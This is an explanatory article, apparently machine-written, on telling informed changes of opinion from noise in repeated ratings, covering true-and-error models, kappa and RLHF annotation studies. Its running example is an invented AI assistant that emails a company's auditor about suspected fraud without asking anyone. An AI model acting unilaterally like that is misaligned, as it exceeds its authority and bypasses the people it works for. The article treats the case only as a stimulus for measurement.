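# Telling informed changes of approval from ordinary rating noise in repeated judgments

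## What a changed rating can mean

People often give different answers to the same question on different days, which complicates research on how people judge artificial intelligence. Developers and researchers ask people whether a system's behaviour is acceptable and use the answers as evidence of what people want. Some people approve at first, then withdraw their approval after learning more about what the system did. They may have changed their minds because they understood it better, or for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Telling these apart is a measurement problem, and survey researchers and psychologists were working on versions of it long before language models existed.

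In an invented example, 400 people read a short description of an AI assistant that finds signs of fraud while sorting a company's invoices and emails the company's auditor without asking anyone. Each person marks "approve" or "disapprove". A week later, randomly split into two groups of 200, they all judge the same behaviour again. The repeat-only group gets no new information. The informed group first reads a fuller account that covers the evidence the assistant had and what happened afterwards. In each group, 148 people (74%) approve at first. At the second judgment, 36 people in the repeat-only group (18%) and 68 in the informed group (34%) switch their answer. A switch in either direction is a reversal, and the reversal rate is the share of repeated judgments that are reversals.

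The 34% reversal rate in the informed group is informative only when compared with the baseline reversal rate, the rate among people who received no new information, so the design needs a repeat-only group. Without one, a researcher might well report that a third of people changed their minds once they knew more, even though 36 people in the repeat-only group switched without learning anything. A rate of 34% is also not unusual enough to interpret on its own. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) drew on 59 surveys and found that about 25% of respondents answer differently the second time, even when nothing material has changed and they do not remember the first time.

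### Preference data

Judgments of this kind are also used to build the models themselves. Preference data consists of people's choices between AI answers or their ratings of single answers. Typically an annotator, the person supplying the labels, sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer.

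Developers collect comparisons because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They can pay people to write ideal answers for a model to imitate, but this is expensive because good answers take time to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness no single answer is correct. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

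The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model behind the scores, already allows for some inconsistency. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, an annotator prefers A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). That probability is about 95% when A scores 3 points higher than B, but only about 55% when A scores 0.2 points higher.

So the model predicts that annotators will waver over near-equal answers, but it still assumes that they waver around something stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that this always holds. They found an annotator in PRISM who had rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

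### Where a reversal comes from

Any one of the 68 reversals in the informed group could have one of five causes, or several at once.

The simplest explanation for a changed rating is a mistake, where someone approves of the assistant's conduct but marks "disapprove". Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, thinks people are more likely to make such errors by misreading the problem, misremembering the information, combining it badly or forgetting what they had decided than by pressing the wrong button.

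Other people reverse because their view is near the borderline. Suppose someone likes to see fraud exposed but dislikes software that acts on its own initiative, and has a 75% chance of approving on any given day. If asked twice, that person will give different answers 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) without having changed their view. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a steady 75% lean as a real, if weak, preference, unlike cases such as the "Hello" ratings, where there was probably no preference. They place judgments that people form on the spot between these two. One annotator rated a model's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because the neutrality seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

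A passing mood can also change a rating. A participant who has just spent an hour fighting with a customer-service chatbot may rate every AI system more harshly that evening and be back to normal by the weekend. An article on Social Science Space about the book *Noise* describes similar variation in a fingerprint analyst who, with only the print to go on, declares a match on one occasion and an inconclusive result on another. The article contrasts this with an analyst who changes the verdict because of extra information. It also points out that nobody can identify noise in a single judgment, only in a set of them. One participant's two answers are not enough to show whether a reversal came from noise or from new information.

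A rating can also change because the participant's view really changed, but for reasons unrelated to the fuller account. A participant might read about an unrelated fraud during the week, or talk the question over with a friend. Birnbaum describes participants in repeated-choice experiments who reversed their preference on twenty out of twenty choice problems between one block of trials and another. If each answer had been an independent coin flip, all twenty would reverse about once in a million attempts, so it is far more plausible that these people had changed what they wanted. For this reason Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, let a person's true preference differ between blocks but assume that two answers within a block can differ only through error.

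Last, the fuller account may have changed the person's view. Someone who approved after reading the short description might disapprove on learning that the assistant had very little evidence. The fuller account could also persuade someone who had disapproved to approve. This is the only one of these causes that cannot affect the repeat-only group.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

In a test-retest design, the same people answer the same questions at least twice. This design measures intra-annotator agreement, which is how often one person gives the same rating to the same item on two occasions. In the repeat-only group, it is 82%. Inter-annotator agreement is how often two different people give the same rating to the same item. In the group's first answers, 148 people approved and 52 did not, so two members picked at random would have matched about 61% of the time.

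Researchers who build datasets routinely report how often people agree with each other, but hardly ever how often a person agrees with their own earlier judgments. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of papers on language processing and found that 56 of more than 80,000 measured this. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers about their annotation projects, and one said of checking over your own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

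Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own test, in which sixteen crowdworkers labelled short texts for four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and labelled them again two weeks later. *Consistency is Key* reports that they agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time. Both rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary text, because the researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Still, much of the apparent disagreement between people may come from individuals giving the same text different labels at different times.

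The same paper proposes a way to read the two figures together, but the experiment did not support it. Under the scheme, people who are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other probably hold different views, while if they are neither consistent nor in agreement, the item is probably ambiguous or the work careless. When researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, the categories had almost no relation to the agreement figures.

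Agreement of either kind is evidence of reliability, which Harvey and colleagues define as whether a measurement can be repeated. Validity is whether the measurement is correct, and a rating can be reliable without being valid. Annotators may agree very closely because they all misunderstand a concept or interpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Similarly, a single annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give very stable ratings of something other than what the developer meant to measure.

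In the invoice example, most of the repeat-only group approved twice, so their approvals count as stable on any measure. But they had read only a short description. If it left out facts that would have settled the matter for them, their approval is stable but uninformed, and asking them a third time would not reveal this. A reversal is not a sign of insight either, since people reverse for all the reasons above.

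### From a reversal rate to an error rate

Under a simple model, the repeat-only group's 18% can be used to estimate the error rate, e, which is the probability that any single answer differs from the view the person holds at that moment. This model, called the true-and-error model, grew out of work on gambling choices by Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971. The basic version that Birnbaum sets out assumes that people keep the same view across both answers, that approvers and disapprovers err at the same rate, that an error on one occasion does not make an error on the other more likely, and that e is below one half.

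Take a person who truly approves. A reversal requires exactly one error. The person can answer correctly and then err, with probability (1 − e)e, or err and then answer correctly, with probability e(1 − e). Together:

reversal rate = 2e(1 − e)

A person who truly disapproves is as likely to reverse as one who truly approves, so the reversal rate doesn't depend on how many people are in each group. Setting the reversal probability 2e(1 − e) equal to 0.18, where e is the error rate, gives e² − e + 0.09 = 0. The solutions are 0.10 and 0.90, and only 0.10 is below one half. For any reversal rate r up to 50%, the error rate is (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.

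One answer in ten is wrong, then, although nearly one person in five reverses, because each person has two opportunities to err. A further 1%, or two people in the group, err both times and look perfectly consistent. The full set of answers in the repeat-only group is this:

| | Approve a week later | Disapprove a week later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve at first | 130 | 18 | 148 |
| Disapprove at first | 18 | 34 | 52 |
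| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The model predicts these counts if 160 of the 200 truly approve and 40 truly disapprove. At the first judgment, 16 of the true approvers and 4 of the true disapprovers mark the wrong answer, which leaves 148 approvals. Although nobody's view changes, 18 people then switch in each direction, which is 12% of those who first approved and 35% of those who first disapproved. The rate is higher among those who first disapproved because they are a small group and nearly a third of them marked the wrong answer by mistake, so more of them are likely to switch at the second judgment.

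The model can also be tested, because it predicts an even split between the two directions of change. If 30 people had gone from approval to disapproval and 6 the other way, the reversal rate would still be 18%, but no value of e would reproduce the table.

The figure of 0.10 may be too high. Birnbaum assumes that views stay the same between questions repeated within one block of trials, but these answers were a week apart. If some of the 36 really did change their view in that time, slips and wavering account for fewer of the reversals, and e is lower than 0.10. Additional repeated answers are needed to tell real changes from errors. The formula can also account for the informed group's 34% without any changed views among the 200 people, by giving an error rate of about 0.22. Nobody could rule out that explanation without a comparison group.

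### Cohen's kappa

Many studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

In the repeat-only group, Pₒ is 0.82. Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if people's second answers were unrelated to their first but 74% still approved each time. A person would then approve twice with probability 0.74 × 0.74 and disapprove twice with probability 0.26 × 0.26, so Pₑ is the sum, about 0.615. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.615)/(1 − 0.615), or about 0.53. A kappa of 0 would mean that people's own earlier answers predict their later ones no better than a stranger's would, and a kappa of 1 would mean that nobody reversed.

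Kappa is hard to compare across studies because it depends heavily on how evenly the answers divide. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two tables that both have 85% agreement. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where the answers divide about evenly and 0.32 in the one where the great majority are "yes". The same happens in the true-and-error model. With an error rate of 0.10, 18% of respondents reverse their answers whatever their true views, but kappa is 0.64 if half of all respondents truly approve and 0.25 if 95% do.

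Kappa can therefore be low even when agreement is fairly high, and in preference data the gap between the two is often wide. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and the average kappa between them was 0.41. This kappa isn't comparable to the 0.53 above, which measures people's agreement with themselves rather than with each other.

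Chance agreement is not observed but, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains, follows from an assumption about how people would answer if the agreement of interest were absent. In the example, the assumption is that people have no lasting view, so 38.5% would reverse. People who do hold views but sometimes misreport them reversed 18% of the time. That 18% is the right baseline for the informed group's 34%, and it comes from asking people again, not from correcting for chance.

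## How often people reverse their own ratings of AI answers

The 18% baseline in the invoice example is invented. Real baselines for ratings of AI answers are scarce because few researchers ask anyone the same question twice. *Consistency is Key*, by Abercrombie and colleagues, covers 56 papers, more than half of them about machine translation. Fifteen of the papers don't give enough detail to work out how long people waited before rating again. In most of the other 41, people repeated their ratings in the same session, so some of them probably remembered their first ratings.

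People judge less consistently when more time passes between their judgments. The review found two papers that compared intervals. In one, annotators matched words in a sentence to words in its translation, and they became steadily less consistent as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, which used rating scales, inconsistencies became more common as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days. A baseline measured within one session will therefore probably be too low for judgments made a week apart.

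### An early retest on translations

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked university students to judge machine translations from German into English. Sixteen students scored single translations from 1 to 5. In another task, fourteen students picked the better of two translations or marked "no preference". The students worked through five batches, and a quarter of the translations came up again in a different batch.

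The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but also works for rating scales and more than two raters. Alpha between a student's first and second answers averaged 0.51 for choices between two translations and 0.40 for five-point scores. Alpha between different students was about 0.23 for both tasks.

The students found choosing between two translations slightly easier than scoring one, and they were more consistent when choosing (0.51 against 0.40). But consistency varied so much from student to student that this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The gap between those figures and the 0.23 for agreement between students is more informative. If all the students had held the same views and differed only through independent slips, they would have agreed with each other as often as with themselves, so some of the disagreement between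 them must have been lasting. Part of it arose because some students marked more generously than others, since alpha between students rose to 0.28 when the researchers adjusted each student's scores for this.

Individuals' inconsistency with their own ratings also lowered agreement between them. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the eight most self-consistent scorers, agreement between students (alpha) rose from 0.28 to 0.51. For choices between two translations, keeping the five most self-consistent students raised alpha from 0.24 to 0.39.

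### Choosing between AI answers a second time

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes the recent retest most like the invoice example. The study tested whether people prefer answers from a chatbot that knows things about them. Each participant saw pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model had written one answer with access to the participant's personal details and the other without. Participants marked one answer as "much better" or "slightly better", or the two as "about the same". Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

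The other 24 comparisons may not all be reversals. Participants preferred one answer in all 75 comparisons the first time, but they could choose "about the same" the second time, and 18% of the judgments in the main study were ties. The reversal rate is therefore at most 32%. If all 24 had switched sides, the formula from the true-and-error model would give an error rate of 0.20, twice the figure in the invoice example. The researchers had used a language model to select pairs of answers with substantial differences, so the answers were not near-copies of each other.

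With only 75 comparisons, the 68% is imprecise. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from 57% to 77%. Even that is too narrow, because the formula assumes independent comparisons and these came from just ten people. Each person supplied seven or eight on average, so one participant who changed every answer would account for about a third of the 24 changed answers. If two repeats from the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the 75 comparisons would give about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 54% and 80%.

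Participants repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (73.9%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (58.6%). The Bradley–Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, since people should waver more over answers they find nearly equal. But the 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from about −7 to 37, even before allowing for clustering, so the study doesn't establish that the two rates differ. The researchers nevertheless thought the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their models only on the strong ones, though people failed to repeat about a quarter of those too.

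In the invoice example, the informed group's reversal rate was 34%, nearly double the repeat-only group's 18%. Using the published 32% as the baseline instead would suggest that the fuller account had almost no effect. But that figure comes from people choosing between two answers again after three days, which is a different task from approving or disapproving of a described behaviour again after a week. No published figure can replace a repeat-only group that does the same task as the informed group.

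*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, provides a much smaller piece of evidence. Annotators read recorded chatbot conversations and tried to predict how the people in them had answered questions about those conversations. One annotator received their own conversation from weeks earlier. They matched 60% of their earlier choices between replies and 80.5% of their earlier answers to two-option questions. They matched slightly more of other people's choices between replies (63.6%). This comparison rests on one person and one of their conversations, and predicting an old answer is not quite the same as judging again.

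### Repeated ratings on a scale

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight annotators rate the similarity of pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5. Each annotator saw three of the pairs again in the same round, at least a dozen items later and with the answers in reverse order. For overall similarity, 16 of the 24 repeated ratings matched exactly. In a second round the next day, 18 of 24 matched for the form of the answers and 19 of 24 for their meaning. No rating in either round moved by more than one point.

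These ratings measure similarity rather than preference, and after a dozen items some annotators may have remembered their first ratings. The rate of change also depends on what counts as a change. People repeated their overall rating exactly 67% of the time (95% interval 47% to 82%) and were always within one point of it. If the researchers had split the scale into "similar" and "not similar", some of the eight one-point moves would have crossed the dividing line and counted as reversals, while others would not have counted at all. So a reversal rate for a yes-or-no question isn't comparable with a rate of change on a scale.

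Stability can also differ between criteria. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, three raters scored the output of medical language models twice, with a break in between. All three were fairly steady on conciseness, but one often changed ratings of factual accuracy. Checking a medical claim takes knowledge and effort, and a rater who looks something up between rounds has a good reason to change the rating. A retest of factual judgments can therefore pick up some informed changes even if the researchers provide no new information.

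### Near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets, neither with a planned retest, for cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent (136 of 683), compared with 35.7% (240 of 673) in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is.

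Neither figure measures how often people reverse their own ratings. The PRISM search matched users' prompts, not the answers they rated, and someone who gives a good answer 90 and a bad answer to the same question 40 is not being inconsistent. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and in 44 the answers came from the same model as well.

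The 19.9% also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers included. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average difference of 23.7 points for PRISM and found that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. Both figures fit the larger pool better. An average of 23.7 points is hard to reach if four in five pairs differ by less than 15 points.

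In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same request twice. The 673 pairs of ratings come from 100 annotators and only seven pairs of similar requests. In four of the seven, the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. In one of these pairs, for example, the first request asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the second asks the same about 14- to 16-year-olds. Annotators who see a difference in harm should give the two requests different scores.

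On the other three pairs, which the researchers judged equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. But the annotators may not have seen the requests as equivalent. In one pair, both requests ask how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the average harm rating was about 80 for one wording and 65 for the other. Random variation would not move the average by 15 points, so many annotators probably saw one wording as more dangerous.

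The 44 pairs with the same prompt, answer and model come closest to a true retest. They include the greeting that one annotator rated 10, 50 and 100, and a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching that another rated 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. They attributed 14 to judgments formed on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task, and the last to a real but unsettled view. In one of the cases of confusion, the model had only repeated the user's words, and the annotator rated this 47 one time and 1 the other.

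The 57% figure applies only to the 44 cases, which were included because their scores differed by at least 15 points. It doesn't show that 57% of all ratings, or even of repeated ratings, reflect no opinion. The analysis left out exact repeats with steady scores, so, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, we can't tell what share of all repeats the 44 represent.

The classification also depends on how the researchers read each exchange. They asked, among other things, whether anybody could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, and they thought nobody could for greetings and thanks. All 18 such exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, partly because of this question. But the annotator who rated a greeting 10 might have been comparing it with a warmer one from another model.

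Ghafouri and colleagues also consider other explanations for their results, the simplest being that the annotators weren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. This is evidence against pure carelessness but doesn't rule it out, since people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a political question.

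Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leans one way, which is evidence against reading it as ordinary noise. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and when the researchers drew small panels from only the more consistent half, the majority verdict changed on 17 requests. Averaging over many ratings would not remove a lean of this kind, though it would remove ordinary noise, which a better statistical model could also absorb, for instance by giving each annotator a separate error rate.

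However, this result relies on a measure of inconsistency that compares how much a person's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random selections of that person's scores. The measure doesn't use repeated ratings, and an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme would also look inconsistent. The result is a good reason to look for one-sided changes in a proper retest, but it doesn't show that people's reversals favour leniency.

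The researchers answer the objection that retests cost too much by saying that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. They concede that nobody yet knows how common such inconsistencies are in other datasets or how much they affect models trained on those datasets.

### Agreement between different people

Figures for agreement between different people are much easier to find. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) obtained the individual ratings behind two large preference datasets that had previously published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.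 Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer was strongly preferred by at least one annotator.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disagreements to find their causes. They concluded that most came from personal taste or unclear prompts rather than mistakes. Length was a factor in about 40% of the cases. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, were a factor in 14% of the cases for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2.

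If annotators disagree because their tastes differ, low agreement between them is weak evidence of how often one person would reverse a rating. But tastes can change, and an annotator who prefers the short answer today may prefer the long one next week. Anyone reading two annotators' labels would still attribute the disagreement to taste. Only repeated ratings from the same people could separate lasting differences in taste from temporary ones.

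Some evidence suggests that indecision contributes to reversals. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read two answers before choosing between them. Annotators who went back and forth between the answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, whereas simply rereading was more common among those who agreed. People who keep switching probably find the two answers nearly equal, which is when reversals should be most frequent, but the researchers did not ask them to choose again.

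Agreement also varies enormously with the task and the raters:

- In *EMPATH* (2026), two psychologists compared transcripts from emotional-support chatbots and agreed on 8 of the 17 pairs, which is no better than chance.
- For *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), six reviewers rated the behaviour of language models. Any two gave exactly the same rating 69.3% of the time on average, or 75.6% when neighbouring ratings counted as a match. The researchers had selected these six from a larger group.
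- For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated chatbot conversations with a shared rubric and regular check-ins. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. Yet in the most common kind of disagreement, 63 of 229, one clinician chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm".

### What filtering does to agreement

Some preference datasets have much higher figures. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. The researchers credit strict recruitment, quality control and the way they processed the ratings. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". The researchers then kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart.

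Keeping only the most similar answers produces high agreement almost regardless of how people rate. Suppose five people each judge the invoice assistant by flipping a coin. At least three coins must land the same way, so the three most similar answers always agree perfectly. A finer scale still inflates agreement, but less.

HelpSteer2 gives an idea of how much filtering annotations can raise measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.878 for the filtered version, while Zhang and colleagues, who kept every annotation, found 0.389. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, because the higher figure is for direct comparisons of two answers and the lower one is for preferences that Zhang and colleagues calculated by subtracting one answer's score from the other's. Developers may have good reasons to train on the filtered data, but its kappa describes only the ratings that were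 kept and is not evidence that the annotators would give the same ratings again.

### An upper limit on the error rate

Unfiltered agreement between people does reveal something about the error rate, because errors make people disagree. Two people who hold the same view and err independently give different answers as often as one person who answers twice reverses, which is 2e(1 − e). People who hold different views disagree more often than this, as long as e is below one half. Therefore

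disagreement between people ≥ 2e(1 − e)

If any two people agree 67% of the time, the error rate is at most (1 − √0.34)/2, or about 0.21.

It can easily be lower, because differing values produce disagreement too. If q is the share of pairs of people who hold the same view, then

agreement = q[1 − 2e(1 − e)] + (1 − q) × 2e(1 − e)

The same 67% agreement is compatible with very different error rates:

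| Pairs of people who hold the same view | Error rate (e) | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.21 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.17 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.12 | 22% |
| 70% | 0.04 | 8% |

In the invoice example, two members of the repeat-only group agree about 61% of the time, so the upper limit on the error rate is 0.26, while the actual rate is 0.10. The limit is loose because a fifth of the group truly disapprove and the rest truly approve.

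*Consistency is Key* measured both kinds of agreement in the same people, which allows a check on real data. When they labelled texts as offensive or not, they agreed with each other 68.3% of the time, so e is at most about 0.20. They agreed with their own labels from two weeks earlier 74.4% of the time, which puts e at about 0.15 if nobody's view had changed.

The 67% is close to what *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found for people choosing between AI answers. Sixteen annotators who had passed a qualification test supplied four judgments for each of 1,752 pairs. Agreement was 67.0% overall and ranged from 59.5% for open questions to 74.3% for reasoning about numbers. These figures measure how often one person matched the most common choice among three others, which is easier than matching one other person because a majority of three is more reliable. If everyone held the same view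 and ties never occurred, 67% agreement with a majority of three would mean an error rate of about 0.25 and a reversal rate of about 38%. Those limits apply to this study, rather than 0.21 and 33%.

The calculation also assumes that people are equally likely to err on every question. Suppose they never err on a third of the questions and flip a coin on the rest. They would still agree with each other 67% of the time and reverse their own ratings 33% of the time, as before, but their average error rate would be 0.33, not 0.21. Uneven difficulty therefore weakens the limit on the error rate e but not the limit on reversals.

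The limit on e also fails when people share biases. People might tend to choose a longer answer because it looks thorough, even when they would prefer the shorter one on reflection. If everybody makes this mistake on a tenth of the pairs and errs independently on the others, 67% agreement is compatible with an overall error rate of about 0.32. The shared mistakes make people agree, so they don't show up in the agreement figure. If the same people made them again in a retest, they wouldn't show up there either, and the reversal rate would still be no more than 33%.

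Reversals can exceed the limit if something moves everyone in the same direction on only one of the two occasions. In the invoice example, a widely reported case of an AI system accusing an innocent employee might come out between the two judgments. Most participants could then approve in the first week and disapprove in the second, even though they agreed with each other in both weeks.

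## How often people reverse their own moral judgments

Approving of what an AI system did is partly a moral judgment, and psychologists have retested the moral judgments of far more people than the ten who compared chatbot answers twice. These studies give an idea of how large a baseline to expect and how much it depends on the case. They can't supply the baseline for the invoice example, because the participants were asked about human conduct or medical priorities.

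### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which causing one death would save several others. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can divert it into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient during a routine operation and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the person should act, from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

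About half of the ratings (49%) moved at least one point, and 14% reversed by crossing the midpoint. Another 11% moved onto or off "neither". The invoice example has no such option, so these raters would have had to pick a side. If they had picked at random, about half would have reversed, and the overall rate would have been closer to 20%.

Many of the reversals were large. A rating has to move at least two points to cross the midpoint, from 3 to 5 or from 5 to 3, but the average reversal was 3.6 points. So the reversals didn't come only from people whose ratings were near the middle of the scale.

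Reversal rates varied considerably between dilemmas. Only 8% of participants reversed their judgment of the surgeon (95% interval 5% to 11%), compared with 20% for the diverted gas (16% to 26%). The rates for the other four dilemmas were between 10% and 16%.

Psychologists more often report stability as a test-retest correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first ratings don't predict the second. Here it averaged 0.66, a little under the 0.70 that many treat as adequate. But a correlation is a poor guide to the reversal rate, since the surgeon dilemma had the fewest reversals and a below-average correlation of 0.61. This is probably because a few large changes lower the correlation a lot when most people give nearly the same rating, which also makes kappa hard to compare across studies.

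Reversals were also spread widely across people. In the first two rounds, 46% of participants reversed on none of the six dilemmas, 33% on one, 16% on two and about 5% on three or more. If everyone were equally likely to reverse on any given dilemma, about 41% would have no reversals and 4% would have three or more. The observed figures are close to these, so a careless minority can't account for most of the reversals.

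### What might explain the reversals

People reverse their judgments of general moral statements about as often as their judgments of sacrificial dilemmas, so the reversals don't seem to come from the dilemmas being unusually hard. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis based on the same experiment, compared the dilemmas with statements from a widely used questionnaire, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. In an existing dataset, 127 people had rated the statements three times. They reversed 13% to 20% of their answers over the first two and a half years, depending on the topic, and 10% to 15% over the following year.

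People reversed their judgments about as often after a week as after a year or more. If lasting changes of view caused most reversals, the rate should be much higher over the longer period, because such changes should accumulate. The comparison is indirect, since the people and the questions were different, but it suggests that much of the instability is already present after a week.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also considered whether people were just more confident the second time. If so, their ratings should have become more extreme, but only 45% of the ratings that changed without touching or crossing the midpoint became more extreme. Greater confidence also couldn't explain a switch from one side to the other.

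People may have changed their judgments because they had reconsidered, which is the explanation that matters most here. A participant might have thought more about the gas leak, for example, or argued about it with a friend. To test this explanation, the researchers invited everyone back for a third round after another week, and the analysis included 241 people. A change made for a reason should usually last, but many of these did not. People who had reversed their judgment of a dilemma between the first and second rounds were much more likely than others to reverse it again between the second and third. The odds were 7.6 times as high in Rehren's analysis and 4.9 times as high in the later article.

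Noise would produce this pattern. Suppose each person's answers vary randomly around a stable view. When someone's first two answers differ, the unusual one is equally likely to be the first or the second, and if it was the second, the person will probably switch back at the third. Exactly half of those who reversed once should therefore reverse again. With a reversal rate of 14%, only about 8% of the others should reverse in the second interval, so the odds of reversing would be about 11 times as high for those who had already reversed. If every reversal were a lasting change of view, people would not tend to switch back. The figures of 4.9 and 7.6 come from models that adjust for differences between people and dilemmas, so they aren't strictly comparable with 11, but they fit a mixture of mostly noise and some lasting change.

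Rehren found that a rise in someone's rating tended to be followed by a fall, with a slope of −0.39 between the two changes. This is closer to the −0.5 expected from pure noise than to the 0 expected from independent lasting changes.

Two further tests gave little support to the idea that people had reconsidered. Participants who scored higher on a measure of open-mindedness were no more likely to reverse their judgments, and two measures of reflective thinking predicted reversals only weakly and in opposite directions. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants directly, 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These participants accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds.

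That 19% could be too high, because it counts all of these people's reversals, including any on dilemmas they hadn't reconsidered. It could also be too low, because the question about thinking covered only thinking outside the study, so someone who noticed a new consideration while rereading the story would have answered "no". People in a repeat-only group in the invoice example could also change their judgments because rereading gives them another chance to think, even though it adds no new information.

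### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) report two studies of kidney allocation, each with fewer than 50 participants. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and they faced the same choices in up to ten sessions. They gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on uncontroversial cases and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Across the studies, the average share of changed answers on controversial cases was around 10% to 18%, and people changed their answers more often when they found a decision difficult and took longer over it.

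Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale and analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Each session contained 60 choices between two patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' positions each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

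The six repeated choices were designed to differ in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. In the two hardest, the features split four against four. In one of these, the first patient has waited nine years rather than seven and has no criminal record, while the second has two convictions for serious crimes but has four children rather than two and would gain 15 years of life rather than 10. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six choices and was higher for choices with more trade-offs.

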